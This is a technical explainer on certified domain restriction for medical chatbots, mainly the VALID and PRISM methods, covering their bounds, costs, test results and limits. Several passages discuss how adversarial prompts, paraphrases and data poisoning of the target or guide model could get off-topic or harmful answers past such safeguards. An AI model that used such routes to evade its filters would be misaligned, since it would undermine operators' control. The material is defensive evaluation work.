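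If the system gets only one try at an answer, it could run the test at the end of each sentence, show the sentences that pass and stop at the first failure. The proof still holds for each stretch of text that the user sees. Neither paper tests this, and the drawbacks are that short texts have loose bounds and some answers would break off halfway.

### What it costs to train a guide

Emde and colleagues first trained their medical guide from scratch, with 50 passes over about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a dataset built from biomedical research articles. They then had Llama-3-8B answer half of the questions and trained the guide on those answers, without the questions, for another 50 passes. The training took about two hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. If an H100 costs three dollars an hour to rent, that is about 50 dollars.

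Emde and colleagues have released the guide from each stage. An operator who switches target models could start from the first-stage guide and repeat only the second stage, if the new target splits text into the same tokens. Retraining changes the guide's scores, so the operator would also have to recompute every certificate.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models with QLoRA, a technique that stores the pretrained parameters at low precision, leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They trained about 5.6 million parameters, less than half a per cent of the number in Llama-3.2-1B, on 20,000 medical and 20,000 off-topic examples. They trained all their models within 24 hours on an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, an older and slower processor than the H100.

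Both budgets are small enough for a hospital or a university department. The PRISM figure excludes the cost of pretraining Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had already paid. Neither figure includes collecting the data, which may well cost more than the computing. Zhang and colleagues argue that good medical answers often require an expert, while off-topic examples are easy to get by removing the medical conversations from a general chat dataset. Their method needs fewer medical examples but still requires off-topic ones. They used Emde and colleagues' guide to remove medical conversations from one of their off-topic datasets and acknowledge that some may remain.

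### Small is not the same as ignorant

A small guide takes little compute to run. A useful guide must also assign low probability to off-topic text, such as text about tax fraud, and whether it does so depends more on its training data than on its size. Zhang and colleagues tried Llama-3.2-1B as a guide without any fine-tuning. When they compared medical and off-topic answers, the off-topic answer had the higher log ratio in only 29 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Although the model is small, its developers trained it on general text, so it assigns fairly high probability to such text.

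The target could act as its own guide by scoring each answer a second time with an empty prompt. That would add as much computing as writing the answer did, and the bound would be close to useless, because Llama-3-8B has learned how people write about tax fraud and would give such text a fairly high score. A large model trained only on medicine might work very well. Emde and colleagues suggest trying one but chose not to, because such models are uncommon and the results would have been less informative about what an operator with limited resources could expect.

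The size of VALID's guide therefore depends largely on how much medical text it was trained on. Emde and colleagues compared guides of 27, 60 and 184 million parameters, all trained on the same data. With the threshold set to refuse 10 per cent of medical answers, the smallest guide made the bound for a typical off-topic answer $10^{24}$ times smaller than the likelihood under the unguarded target. The figure was $10^{35}$ for the middle guide and $10^{33}$ for the largest. They suspect that the largest guide had begun to memorise its limited training data. But it gave the best domain certificates, so they cautiously conclude that larger guides tend to be better.

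The tested guides differ in size more than their total parameter counts suggest. Each guide needs a table with an entry for every token in Llama 3's large vocabulary, and this table takes up about 25 million of the smallest guide's 27 million parameters. Its other layers have fewer than 3 million parameters, compared with about 85 million in the largest guide. Even this small network can separate the two kinds of text. The table also limits how much an operator can save by shrinking the guide, because the guide has to use the whole table to give each token a probability.

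PRISM's guide has been trained on text about tax, poetry and programming, then fine-tuned to give such text a low score, so it doesn't have to be unfamiliar with those subjects. This lets the operator use a model that handles language much better, but the operator has to supply examples of what to reject.

### What a small guide fails to understand

Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their guide may have little semantic understanding or knowledge of the world. They expect that in most cases it can't distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings. They write that VALID is probably incapable of "*aligning* the model, rather than *shushing* it". A chatbot that VALID keeps from talking about tax can still give incorrect medical advice.

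The test makes this weakness worse because it averages over the whole answer. Suppose a 20-token answer correctly tells a patient not to combine two drugs, and a false version differs by one word. The target gives both versions the same probability, but the guide has learned something about these drugs and makes the wrong word eight times less likely than the right one. The false answer's log ratio is then 3 bits higher, or only 0.15 bits per token. If the correct answer has a log ratio of 1 bit per token and the threshold is 2, the false one has 1.15 and passes. For the test to reject it, the guide would have to make the wrong word about a million times less likely than the right one, which even a guide very well trained on pharmacology would rarely do.

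Zhang and colleagues object that a guide trained from scratch may judge answers by surface features such as style and terminology. It could then accept an off-topic answer written in clinical language or reject a good medical answer written in everyday language. They add that many organisations have little text of their own to train on, which weakens such a guide further. On a test with false but plausible medical explanations, the guides trained from scratch did worse than the untuned Llama-3.2-1B. Training on general text therefore seems to help with subtle errors, even though it makes an untuned model a poor judge of topic.

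### Could a small medical model answer the questions itself?

If the guide is trained only on medicine, an operator might drop the target model and use the guide to answer patients directly. A model trained on nothing about tax fraud is unlikely to give useful advice on it, whatever the prompt. The existing guide can't answer patients because it was trained on answers without their questions, so Emde and colleagues trained a comparable small model on whole sequences and measured its performance.

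The researchers ran this test on an artificial task, not on medicine. Each sequence contains a string of characters, four letters and a result. The first of the four letters specifies whether to sort the characters, sort them in reverse, add one to each or separate even from odd. The allowed domain is sorting whole numbers. They trained the small model only on that task and a larger general model on all the tasks, then gave both the beginnings of 1,000 in-domain sequences and counted how many each completed correctly. The small model completed 60 to 67 per cent correctly, depending on how much of the sequence it was given, and the general model 91 to 93 per cent.

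This is weak evidence about medicine. Neither model had learned any human language, and the general model's layers had about 32 times as many parameters, so its advantage is unsurprising. Emde and colleagues also present the result as a comparison between the guide and the certified system, but the figures are for the target alone. The certified system would be somewhat less accurate because of wrong refusals. Their conclusion is still very plausible for the medical guide, since 200,000 question-and-answer pairs are too few to teach an untrained network to hold a conversation.

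A more realistic choice is a large general model fine-tuned on medicine. It can hold a conversation, but it keeps what it learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning doesn't confine it to medicine. Fine-tuning may even make it more dangerous. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,100 high-risk medical queries, on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and had GPT-5 judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of the queries, and a medical version of it, Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, to 61.2 per cent. Another medical version reached only 4.8 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how developers fine-tune the model.

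### A large judge that reads the prompt

A large model that reads both the prompt and the answer could correct several of the guide's weaknesses. It could use the prompt to judge whether "twice a day" is good advice about an antibiotic or an odd reply to a question about mortgages, and it would be more likely to detect a "not" that makes an answer dangerous. For the 300-token prompt and 100-token answer above, a judge the size of the target would process the same 400 tokens as the target, doubling the computation. The waiting time would increase by much less, because the judge reads the text in parallel and writes only a short verdict.

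In exchange, the operator gives up the bound, because the judge also reads whatever the attacker writes. Judges can be unstable even without an attacker. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether the verdicts of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and a Claude Haiku model, stayed the same under rewording. Every model changed some verdicts, and in every area of risk at least one model did. Withholding the prompt from the judge would restore an all-or-nothing guarantee, but the judge would lose the context that made it attractive.

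A large judge isn't always more accurate than a small one on a narrow task. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained two small models to recognise off-topic requests and compared them with GPT-4o mini, which received only a description of the task. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of off-topic requests caught and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o mini and a detector with only 33 million parameters both scored 0.97, and the other small detector scored 0.99. The comparison favours the small models because GPT-4o generated both their training examples and the test.

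### Guard classifiers

The two detectors of Chua and colleagues are closer in size to VALID's guide than to a large judge, but they work differently. They estimate from the operator's instructions and the user's request whether the request falls outside the instructions. They don't use the answer, although Emde and colleagues describe them as classifying outputs. A check takes about 0.03 seconds on a Tesla T4, a modest Nvidia processor. Because the check happens before the target has written anything, refusing a request takes almost no compute, and an accepted answer can appear word by word.

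The detectors come with no guarantee, and their scores fell on requests unlike those they were trained on. On JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmless and adversarial prompts, the 33-million-parameter detector's F1 score dropped from 0.97 to 0.83 and the other's from 0.99 to 0.72. An operator could still put such a detector in front of VALID. It would turn away many of the off-topic requests that otherwise use up all the tries, and the certificate would remain valid, because refusing a request can only lower the probability of releasing an answer. However, the detector would add some wrong refusals, and the operator would still have to wait for the whole answer before showing it, because VALID has to check it.

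Llama Guard and similar models screen for a list of harms, while VALID's guide is used to keep answers within medicine. A harmless love poem or working computer program should pass a harm filter, although a health service may want neither. Medical advice, however, can count as a hazard. Hewitt, Al Tamimi and colleagues point out in *A Health-Focused Risk Taxonomy for AI* that Llama Guard's list prohibits specialised advice in finance, medicine and law, with little further explanation. The operator of a medical chatbot would have to rewrite that category before using the filter.

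Guard models accept a new list of harms in their instructions, but small ones don't always apply it well. Hewitt and colleagues listed eight healthcare risks with the help of clinicians and other specialists, including harmful advice, lack of emotional support and unsuitable topics such as politics. They wrote one user message for each risk and gave these to six guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian flagged six of the eight messages. None of the other five models flagged more than two, and none of those five flagged the message on an unsuitable topic, the nearest equivalent to domain restriction. On an ordinary laptop processor, Granite Guardian took about 34 seconds per message and the smallest Llama Guard took about 2 seconds.

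Eight messages are far too few to rank the models. All of them were unsafe, so a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly, and the test couldn't measure how many good questions each model would block. The result does fit a wider view in the field. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (2025) cites three studies that call for constraints designed for specific areas such as healthcare.

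The four guard models in the larger test by Li and colleagues prevented some unsafe answers, but their blocking was brittle and they seldom steered the user towards safe help. VALID's guide would be no substitute for them on these queries, because it scores text by its resemblance to medicine. Instructions for an undetectable poisoning, written in the language of pharmacology, look like medical text, so the guide is unlikely to reject them.

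## What does the certificate promise, and what does it leave open?

The theorem behind VALID proves that the certified system gives each particular answer with at most a known probability, whatever the prompt. The prompt is everything the target model receives before it answers, including the operator's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and attached documents. The operator can therefore change all of these without recomputing the certificates.

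The guarantee would hold even if someone tampered with the target model. Emde and colleagues list data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a model's training data, among the known ways to get around existing safeguards. A poisoned target might readily give tax-fraud advice, but the bound depends only on the guide, the threshold $k$ and the number of tries $T$, so it still holds as long as the software records the target's real probabilities. A poisoned guide is more dangerous because it might give the attacker's text a high score. The theorem would remain true, but the operator would notice the problem only by computing the bound for that text.

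The bound also covers an attacker who chooses each prompt after reading all the earlier answers, because the same limit applies to every request. After $n$ requests, the expected number of times he has received the answer $y$ is at most $n\epsilon_y$. The paper doesn't prove this separately, but it follows from adding the limits for the individual requests.

### Why a stronger attack doesn't help

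The system rejects any answer whose probability, given the prompt, exceeds a limit. Emde and colleagues prove that an attacker with one try does best with a prompt that makes his chosen answer as likely as possible without exceeding that limit.

The off-topic answer from the worked example already fails the test after an ordinary prompt. To get it released, the attacker would have to make it about 90 million times less likely than it was after that prompt. It would then appear about once in $10^{28}$ requests.

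Emde and colleagues also give practical reasons why the certified system should be harder to attack. The attacker has to solve a constrained search problem, which is generally harder than an unconstrained one, and the constraint applies to the whole answer, so it can't be met one token at a time. They also expect the guide to be a custom model that the attacker can't inspect. An operator who uses their released guide loses that advantage. The certificate is the same either way, because the proof allows for an attacker who knows everything.

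The weak point of this result is that it assumes an attacker who wants one exact sequence of tokens. Someone who wants help with tax fraud would accept any wording of the same instructions.

### One answer and the whole forbidden set

Emde and colleagues don't try to add up the atomic certificates over the whole forbidden set, but their theorem allows one more step towards a bound on getting any forbidden answer. Let $\mathbb{F}_N$ be the forbidden answers that are $N$ tokens long. Every one of them has the same factor $2^{kN} \cdot T$ in its bound, so the sum becomes

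$$P(y \in \mathbb{F}_N \mid x) \le \sum_{y \in \mathbb{F}_N} 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y) = 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(\mathbb{F}_N),$$

where $G(\mathbb{F}_N)$ is the guide's total probability on those answers. In other words, it is the chance that the guide, if it were writing text itself, would write some forbidden answer of that length.

A well-trained medical guide should make the single number $G(\mathbb{F}_N)$ small, but the bound multiplies it by $2^{kN}$. In the VALID paper's medical test, the threshold that best separated medical from off-topic answers was $k = 5.35$, so for 50-token answers this factor is $2^{267.5}$, or about $3 \times 10^{80}$. Even with a single try, the bound is below one only if the guide would write a forbidden 50-token answer less than once in $3 \times 10^{80}$ attempts.

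No ordinary language model is likely to meet that condition. Since $2^{5.35}$ is about 41, the guide would have to give, on average, less than 2.5 per cent of its probability at each step to all the tokens that keep a text on course for a forbidden answer. Once a text has started to explain tax returns, those tokens include words such as "the", "of" and "and". These words are also among the most common in medical writing, so a guide trained only on medical text will still give them substantial probability. The summed bound is therefore almost certainly greater than one, so it places no limit on the probability of a forbidden answer.

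Lowering the threshold $k$ would tighten the bound quickly. At $k = 0$ the factor $2^{kN}$ disappears, and the chance of a forbidden answer is at most $T$ times the guide's chance of generating one. But the system would then release an answer only if it was no more likely under the target than under the guide. Most good medical answers would fail this test, because the target's probabilities take the question into account and the guide's don't.

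A system can satisfy a domain certificate with a very small $\epsilon$ and still go off topic every time. For example, a 50-token plan for tax fraud with thirty places where either of two words would do has $2^{30}$ versions, or about 1.07 billion. If the target always produced one of these versions, all equally likely, each would have a probability just below $10^{-9}$. A system certified at $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$ could release any of them, so the user would always get the plan.

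VALID is unlikely to fail this badly, because the bounds for long off-topic answers are usually far below $10^{-9}$. The example only shows that $\epsilon$ doesn't rule out such a failure. How often the system goes off topic depends on the share of off-topic answers that fail the test. Researchers can measure that share for the prompts they try, but, as with an uncertified filter, they have no proof that it stays the same for other prompts.

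### What "once a year" allows

The same problem affects the once-a-year example, in which a deployer with about 315 million requests a year certifies at $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$. This is more than strict enough for one named answer, which would be expected at most about 0.3 times a year even if every request were a perfect attack aimed at it. Ordinary traffic would produce it far less often. For a list of 1,000 answers, however, the certificate allows up to about 315 expected occurrences a year, or nearly one a day.

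| Answers on the list | Upper limit on expected occurrences a year at $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$ | $\epsilon$ that allows one a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 1,000 | 315 | $3 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 1 million | 315,000 | $3 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 1 billion | 315 million (every request) | $3 \times 10^{-18}$ |

The last row is roughly the tax-fraud plan with its billion wordings.

The limit of 315 is pessimistic for a real list, because it applies the worst answer's bound to all 1,000 answers. An operator can get a less pessimistic limit by adding up the 1,000 atomic certificates, which takes hardly any more work than finding the largest. Multiplying that sum by the number of requests gives the figure for the once-a-year example.

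The risk also grows with the number of requests. If a deployer limits each account to 10,000 requests a year, $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$ means that the holder of one account has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of extracting a particular answer in that time. The chance of extracting at least one of the 1,000 answers on the list is at most 1 per cent. Someone with many accounts could send more requests.

### How far the test set reaches

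All these figures concern answers that somebody has written down. On their project page, Emde and colleagues describe the certificate as one "on a finite set of out-of-domain responses".

A domain certificate computed from a finite set of test answers may be much too low, but it can't be too high, because the largest bound in a sample can't exceed the largest bound in the set it comes from. Adding more test answers can only raise the reported figure or leave it unchanged.

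Suppose an operator draws 1,000 off-topic answers at random from some source and sets $k$ so that the worst of them just meets the chosen $\epsilon$. The operator can then be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.3 per cent of all answers in that source exceed $\epsilon$. This is reassuring about typical answers, but much less so about the worst one. If the operator drew another 1,000 answers from the same source, there would be an even chance that at least one broke the certificate, because the worst of the 2,000 is equally likely to be in either batch.

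Attackers don't draw answers at random from the source the operator used to list off-topic answers. In the medical experiment, Emde and colleagues took their off-topic answers from SQuAD, a dataset of general-knowledge questions whose answers are short passages copied from Wikipedia. These passages don't represent love poems, computer programs or plans for tax fraud well. The certificate is proven to hold for every prompt, without assumptions about how prompts are distributed, but it covers unlisted answers only to the extent that they resemble the listed ones.

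The certificate can change greatly with the test set. Zhang and colleagues took off-topic answers from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with 25 language models. On these, VALID had to refuse more than half of the medical answers to reach any $\epsilon$ below one. In the original test, which used Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, it reached $10^{-5}$ while refusing 15 per cent of the medical answers. The two experiments differ in other ways, but an operator can't assume that a certificate computed on Wikipedia passages will hold for chatbot answers.

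A single entry can also decide the result. In the experiment on computer science news, Emde and colleagues found strings such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" repeated, and both models gave these strings the highest likelihoods. The researchers therefore used the 99.99th percentile in place of the maximum and reported it as the maximum. They reasoned sensibly that the strings mean nothing and that no one would misuse a chatbot to get them. The strings would also fall outside the forbidden set as the paper defines it. But the reported value is no longer a certificate for the complete test set.

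Atomic certificates don't have this weakness, because the operator can compute one for any text. If users start asking a health chatbot for betting tips, the operator can write or collect examples, score them with the guide and see the same day how strong the protection is, without simulating any attacks.

### Long answers are improbable anyway

If the target model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.1, the answer's likelihood is $10^{-50}$ even without a safeguard. That is 40 orders of magnitude below a certificate of $10^{-10}$.

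The certificate isn't worthless, though, because the two numbers describe different situations. The likelihood of $10^{-50}$ applies to one ordinary prompt. A hostile prompt might raise it to nearly one, and the certificate covers that prompt as well. A fair comparison would set the worst prompt for the unguarded model against the worst prompt for the certified system. Emde and colleagues define the constriction ratio for this purpose:

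$$CR_k = \frac{\epsilon_y(L)}{\epsilon_y(M)},$$

where $\epsilon_y(L)$ is the smallest bound that holds for the target model alone and $\epsilon_y(M)$ is the one for the certified system. A ratio of one means that the safeguard has gained nothing for that answer.

The numerator is hard to bound, because the only known bound for a general model is the trivial one. Emde and colleagues therefore use the answer's likelihood given its prompt in the dataset, which they call a crude approximation. An ordinary prompt makes the unguarded model look safer than it is, so the reported ratio understates the improvement. For the 20-token answer in the worked example, the ratio is about $9 \times 10^7$. If some hostile prompt could raise the answer's likelihood under the unguarded model to 0.5, the ratio for the worst prompt would be at least $4.5 \times 10^{27}$.

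With this substitute in the numerator, the constriction ratio also has a simpler meaning, which the paper doesn't spell out. Let $r$ be the answer's log ratio per token after the ordinary prompt, the quantity that the system compares with $k$. Then

$$\log_2 CR_k = N_y\,(r - k) - \log_2 T .$$

With one try, the ratio is above one exactly when the answer fails the test, so the share of off-topic answers with a ratio above one is the true rejection rate on the same data. The size of the ratio depends on how far the answer exceeded the threshold and how long it was.

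Emde and colleagues describe answers with large ratios as many orders of magnitude less likely under the certified system. After the ordinary prompt, the system always rejects such an answer, so it can never be returned. The bound matters for other prompts, after which the system might accept the answer.

The formula also shows that the ratio doesn't fully correct for length. The off-topic answer in the worked example is 1.32 bits per token over the threshold. At 20 tokens this gives a ratio of about $10^8$, and at 200 tokens about $10^{80}$, although the guide is no better at recognising each off-topic token. Ratios from datasets with different answer lengths are therefore hard to compare, and very large ones, such as those Zhang and colleagues report for PRISM, call for some caution.

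Differences in answer length can also make a method look worse. In the medical test of Emde and colleagues, the off-topic answers tended to be much shorter than the medical ones, which loosened their bounds regardless of subject. The researchers then resampled both groups to have the same distribution of lengths, between 15 and 38 tokens. The bounds became tighter for off-topic answers and looser for medical ones, as a deployer would want.

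### Would a simpler filter promise as much?

Since the proof works with any fixed score for each answer, much simpler systems can also provide a certificate. For example, a filter that applies a fixed rule to the answer alone gives every answer it rejects a probability of zero, which is lower than any bound from VALID.

A filter that blocked only the 1,000 answers in the test set would have a domain certificate of zero on that set, but an attacker could get past it by moving a comma. Neither the VALID paper nor the PRISM paper discusses such a filter, but it shows that a tiny $\epsilon$ on a test set is evidence of wider protection only if the guide would also give low scores to texts outside the set. It is reasonable to expect this of VALID's guide, which never trained on the off-topic answers. It gives them low scores because they don't resemble medical text, and many other off-topic texts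 don't either.

A stronger alternative would use the same guide but ignore the target's probabilities. It would release an answer only if the guide's average probability per token was above a fixed cut-off, say 0.03. In the worked example, it would accept the medical answer, at 0.05 per token, and reject the off-topic one, at 0.01. The combined probability of releasing any answer below the cut-off would be zero, however many wordings there were, so those answers would not raise the problem of the summed bound. VALID sometimes rejects a good answer because the target gave it too high a probability, and this filter would avoid that too.

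The likelihood ratio may sort answers better than the guide's likelihood alone. The guide will assign a low likelihood to a correct medical answer that contains a rare drug name, so a filter with a fixed cut-off may reject the answer. The target may also assign the name a low probability, which would partly cancel the effect in the ratio. Gangal and colleagues measured a large gain over plain likelihood on short commands to dialogue systems, but the size of the gain in medicine is unknown. Emde and colleagues plot the guide's likelihoods and show that the gap between medical and off-topic answers widens with length, but neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report how well the guide's score alone would sort the answers. That comparison would be easy to run and would show how much of the method's performance comes from the ratio.

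The ratio also limits the damage when the guide makes a mistake. Suppose the guide assigns an average probability of 0.04 per token to a 20-token off-topic answer. The simple filter accepts it, so an attacker who gets the target to repeat the text word for word can get it every time. With $k = 2$, VALID limits the probability of that text to $0.16^{20}$, or about $10^{-16}$. This is a real gain if the danger lies in the exact wording, as it might with a defamatory sentence or a working password, but a much smaller one if any paraphrase would do, because the limit applies to each paraphrase separately.

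An operator could release only answers that pass both the cut-off and the ratio test. Answers below the cut-off would then have probability zero, and the rest would keep their bounds under VALID, since an extra test can't make an answer more likely to be released on a single try. The theorem still holds with several tries, because its proof already covers the case where every earlier try fails. However, the system would refuse more good medical answers, particularly those with unusual terms.

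An operator can make $\epsilon$ as small as desired by lowering $k$, but the system then refuses more often. A system that always abstains has a perfect certificate of zero. A value of $\epsilon$ is therefore informative only alongside the false rejection rate at the same threshold.

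## How well did a guide trained only on medical text perform?

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical question answering, with Llama-3-8B as the target and their 184-million-parameter model as the guide. They first checked answers taken from existing datasets, then answers the target wrote. VALID did much better on the dataset answers, but a working chatbot would have to check the answers it writes.

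### The test answers

The medical answers come from PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research that Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built from the abstracts of published papers. Each item has a question, the abstract without its conclusion, the conclusion as a long answer, and a one-word answer (yes, no or maybe). For example, one question is whether taking statins before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (a kind of irregular heartbeat) afterwards. The long answer is the researchers' conclusion that statins seem to do so, and the one-word answer is yes.

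Two medical students chose the one-word answers for the 1,000 items that Emde and colleagues used as their medical test set. For another 211,000 items, a program turned each paper's title into a question and set the answer to yes or no depending on whether the title contained a negation. The guide's training items, about 200,000 of them, almost certainly come from this second group. The artificial questions matter little because the guide scores only answers, and the conclusions in those are real.

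The guide was first trained on the closing sentences of research papers, and its medical test uses the same kind of text. A chatbot would rarely answer a patient in that style. The second round of training used answers that Llama-3-8B wrote to PubMedQA questions, which gave the guide examples closer to the text it would check in use.

The off-topic answers are Wikipedia passages from SQuAD. Emde and colleagues removed articles on subjects such as asthma, antibiotics and the Black Death, along with some ambiguous short answers. A phrase copied from an encyclopedia article on geography differs from a research conclusion in style as well as subject, so the two sets are easier to tell apart than, say, medical and financial advice from the same chatbot.

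### Results on the dataset answers

With the threshold at $k = 5.35$, VALID rejected 99 per cent of the off-topic answers and 1 per cent of the medical ones. This threshold gave the highest Youden's J, which here is the true rejection rate minus the false rejection rate. VALID scored 0.98, where a perfect score is 1.

The median constriction ratio at this threshold was $10^{19}$, so for half of the off-topic answers, the bound that holds for every prompt was at least $10^{19}$ times smaller than the likelihood the unguarded target assigned to the answer after its ordinary question.

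Emde and colleagues also report results for a stricter threshold, at which the system rejects 10 per cent of the medical answers. The median ratio rose to about $10^{24}$, and for 99 per cent of the off-topic answers the ratio was above $10^{6.3}$, or about two million. At least 95 per cent of the off-topic answers had an atomic certificate below $10^{-10}$. An answer fails the test if its ratio is above one, so the system must have rejected at least 99 per cent of the off-topic answers, about the same share as before. The stricter threshold therefore gives tighter bounds, but it rejects nine more medical answers in every hundred and catches almost no more off-topic ones.

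The atomic certificates of medical and off-topic answers overlapped more here than in the experiments on Shakespeare and computer science news. Matching the two groups by length reduced the overlap, but the matched range covers only 67 per cent of the medical answers and 58 per cent of the off-topic ones. That range also excludes the shortest answers, which tend to have the loosest bounds, so the matching does not improve the domain certificate on the full test set.

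In the two non-medical experiments, the bounds tightened most for the off-topic answers that the target was most likely to write. Emde and colleagues consider this favourable because users are most likely to see those answers. The pattern follows partly from the definition, because the target's likelihood is the numerator of the ratio. They don't report this analysis for medicine.

### From a chosen certificate to a threshold

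Emde and colleagues expect operators to start from the certificate they need and then look for a threshold $k$ and a number of tries $T$ that provide it. The largest bound in the off-topic test set $\mathcal{D}_{\mathbb{F}}$ has to equal $\epsilon$, which gives the equation

$$\max_{y \in \mathcal{D}_{\mathbb{F}}} \{ kN_y + \log T + \log G(y) \} = \log \epsilon .$$

For a fixed $T$, each off-topic answer sets its own upper limit on $k$, and the lowest limit applies to the whole system:

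$$k = \min_{y \in \mathcal{D}_{\mathbb{F}}} \frac{\log \epsilon - \log T - \log G(y)}{N_y} .$$

The operator needs only the guide's scores to calculate this. The operator then runs the check on medical answers at that $k$ and counts the refusals. If there are too many, the operator has to accept a larger $\epsilon$ or train a better guide.

The table gives the limits on $k$ for three invented off-topic answers of different lengths, with one try. The guide gives every token a probability of 0.01.

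| Length of the off-topic answer | Largest $k$ for $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ | Largest $k$ for $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 4.98 | 3.32 |
| 20 tokens | 5.81 | 4.98 |
| 40 tokens | 6.23 | 5.81 |

If $\epsilon$ were ignored, the limit would be $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ for all three answers. Each factor of $10^5$ in the certificate takes 16.6 bits from an answer's total allowance, which is 1.66 bits per token for the shortest answer and 0.42 for the longest. Short answers therefore tend to determine $k$, which the system applies to answers of every length. Allowing five tries takes another 2.3 bits, so with these three answers in the test set, the operator would have to lower $k$ by a further 0.23.

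On the real test set, with one try, a domain certificate of $10^{-5}$ required a threshold that rejected 15 per cent of the medical answers. Many of these rejections were needed to bound a small number of off-topic answers. At the threshold that rejected 10 per cent of the medical answers, at least 95 per cent of the off-topic answers had bounds below $10^{-10}$, but the worst bound was still above $10^{-5}$.

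### Why the best threshold for sorting gives a weak certificate

Sorting works best when the threshold lies between the log ratios of the medical answers and those of the off-topic ones. At $k = 5.35$ only 1 per cent of the off-topic answers still pass, so a lower threshold can't reject many more of them, but it does reject more medical answers. The bound still shrinks as $k$ falls, because it depends on $k$ and the guide's score, not on the log ratios of other answers. Lowering $k$ by one bit makes the bound for a 20-token answer about a million times smaller.

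The paper doesn't give the domain certificate at $k = 5.35$, but its other figures allow an estimate. On a second medical benchmark, the system scored about 37 per cent both at $\epsilon = 1$ and at the threshold where the median constriction ratio is $10^{20}$, so these two thresholds must be nearly the same. At $k = 5.35$ the median ratio is $10^{19}$, so that threshold is slightly looser and its $\epsilon$ is about 1 or more. This means $k = 5.35$, the threshold that sorts best, probably gives no useful domain certificate on this test set, even though most individual answers have very small bounds.

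An operator who mainly wants to keep ordinary users on the subject could still reasonably choose the best sorting threshold. Getting a proven limit on every answer in the test set requires refusing more medical questions.

### Answers that the target wrote itself

In a second test, Emde and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the questions from both datasets and checked the answers it wrote, with one try per question. At the threshold that sorted these answers best, the median constriction ratio for off-topic answers was about $10^{40}$, compared with $10^{19}$ for the dataset answers. Part of the increase is probably due to length, since language models tend to be wordy and the logarithm of the ratio grows with the length of the answer.

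Emde and colleagues describe these findings as in line with the earlier ones. However, the constriction ratios that they list for their different guides suggest that sorting was a good deal worse. Since a rejected answer is one with a ratio above one, the percentiles show roughly what share the system rejected. These are the figures for the main guide, with the last column worked out from its percentiles:

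| Medical answers rejected | Constriction ratio, 10th percentile | Constriction ratio, median | Off-topic answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10^{-198}$ | $10^{-10}$ | fewer than 50% |
| 5% | $10^{-42}$ | $10^{18}$ | 50% to 90% |
| 10% | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{33}$ | 50% to 90% |
| 20% | $10^{3}$ | $10^{50}$ | more than 90% |
| 25% | $10^{7}$ | $10^{60}$ | more than 90% |

When the system rejected 1 per cent of the medical answers, it let through more than half of the off-topic answers that the target wrote. At the same false rejection rate, it had stopped 99 per cent of the off-topic answers from the dataset. To stop 90 per cent of the target's off-topic answers, the system has to reject between 10 and 20 per cent of the medical ones. The threshold that sorts the answers best seems to lie in that range too, since its median ratio of $10^{40}$ falls between the values for 10 and 20 per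 cent.

A domain certificate also leads to more false rejections for generated answers than for dataset answers. In the paper's plot, the false rejection rate for generated answers appears to start at roughly 40 per cent for $\epsilon = 1$, which guarantees nothing, and it rises as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The 15 per cent rate for $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ applies only to the dataset answers.

A few unusual medical answers may account for much of the difference. The median ratio changes by 28 orders of magnitude between false rejection rates of 1 and 5 per cent, so the threshold must fall steeply over that range. This would happen if a small group of medical answers had much higher log ratios than the rest. To accept nearly all medical answers, an operator needs a threshold so loose that most off-topic answers also pass. The paper doesn't examine the unusual medical answers, so it is unclear whether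 they are good answers that the guide scored wrongly or poor answers from the target.

### More than one try

Five tries roughly halved the false rejection rate in the medical experiment, but this gain depends on the temperature, which Emde and colleagues kept at 1. At a temperature near zero, the target model writes almost the same answer each time, so a second try is likely to fail as well. An operator who lowers the temperature to get more consistent medical advice would lose most of the benefit.

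Emde and colleagues measured how extra tries affect medical questions and the domain certificate, but not how often off-topic requests get an answer. This could matter because, in the table above, more than a tenth of off-topic answers pass on a single try at a threshold that rejects 10 per cent of medical answers. If exactly a tenth passed, five tries could let through as many as 41 per cent of off-topic requests. The real share would be lower if some requests nearly always fail and others nearly always pass. An operator could also offset some of the increase by using the extra tries to lower $k$ while keeping the false rejection rate the same.

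### The certified benchmark

False rejection rates measure how often the system refuses medical answers, but not how useful the system remains. Emde and colleagues therefore adapted the PubMedQA benchmark to measure the target's accuracy and the guide's refusals together. They call the adapted benchmark PubMedQA@$\epsilon$ and calculate its score in two parts.

In the first part, the researchers give the target the question and the abstract without its conclusion. They take the most likely of yes, no and maybe as its answer and compare it with the correct label. In the second part, they use the same prompt but supply the dataset's long answer. They set $k$ so that the system has the chosen domain certificate on the SQuAD answers, then check whether the long answer passes the test. An item counts as correct only if the target's label was correct and the long answer passed.

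One example question is whether Fournier's gangrene, a severe infection, is still dangerous. The target has to choose "yes", and the system separately has to accept the researchers' conclusion that the disease remains a surgical emergency despite extensive treatment.

| System | Score | Correct items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Target without the check | 73.4% | none |
| Certified at $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ | 66.7% | 9% |
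| Certified at $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$ | 47.7% | 35% |

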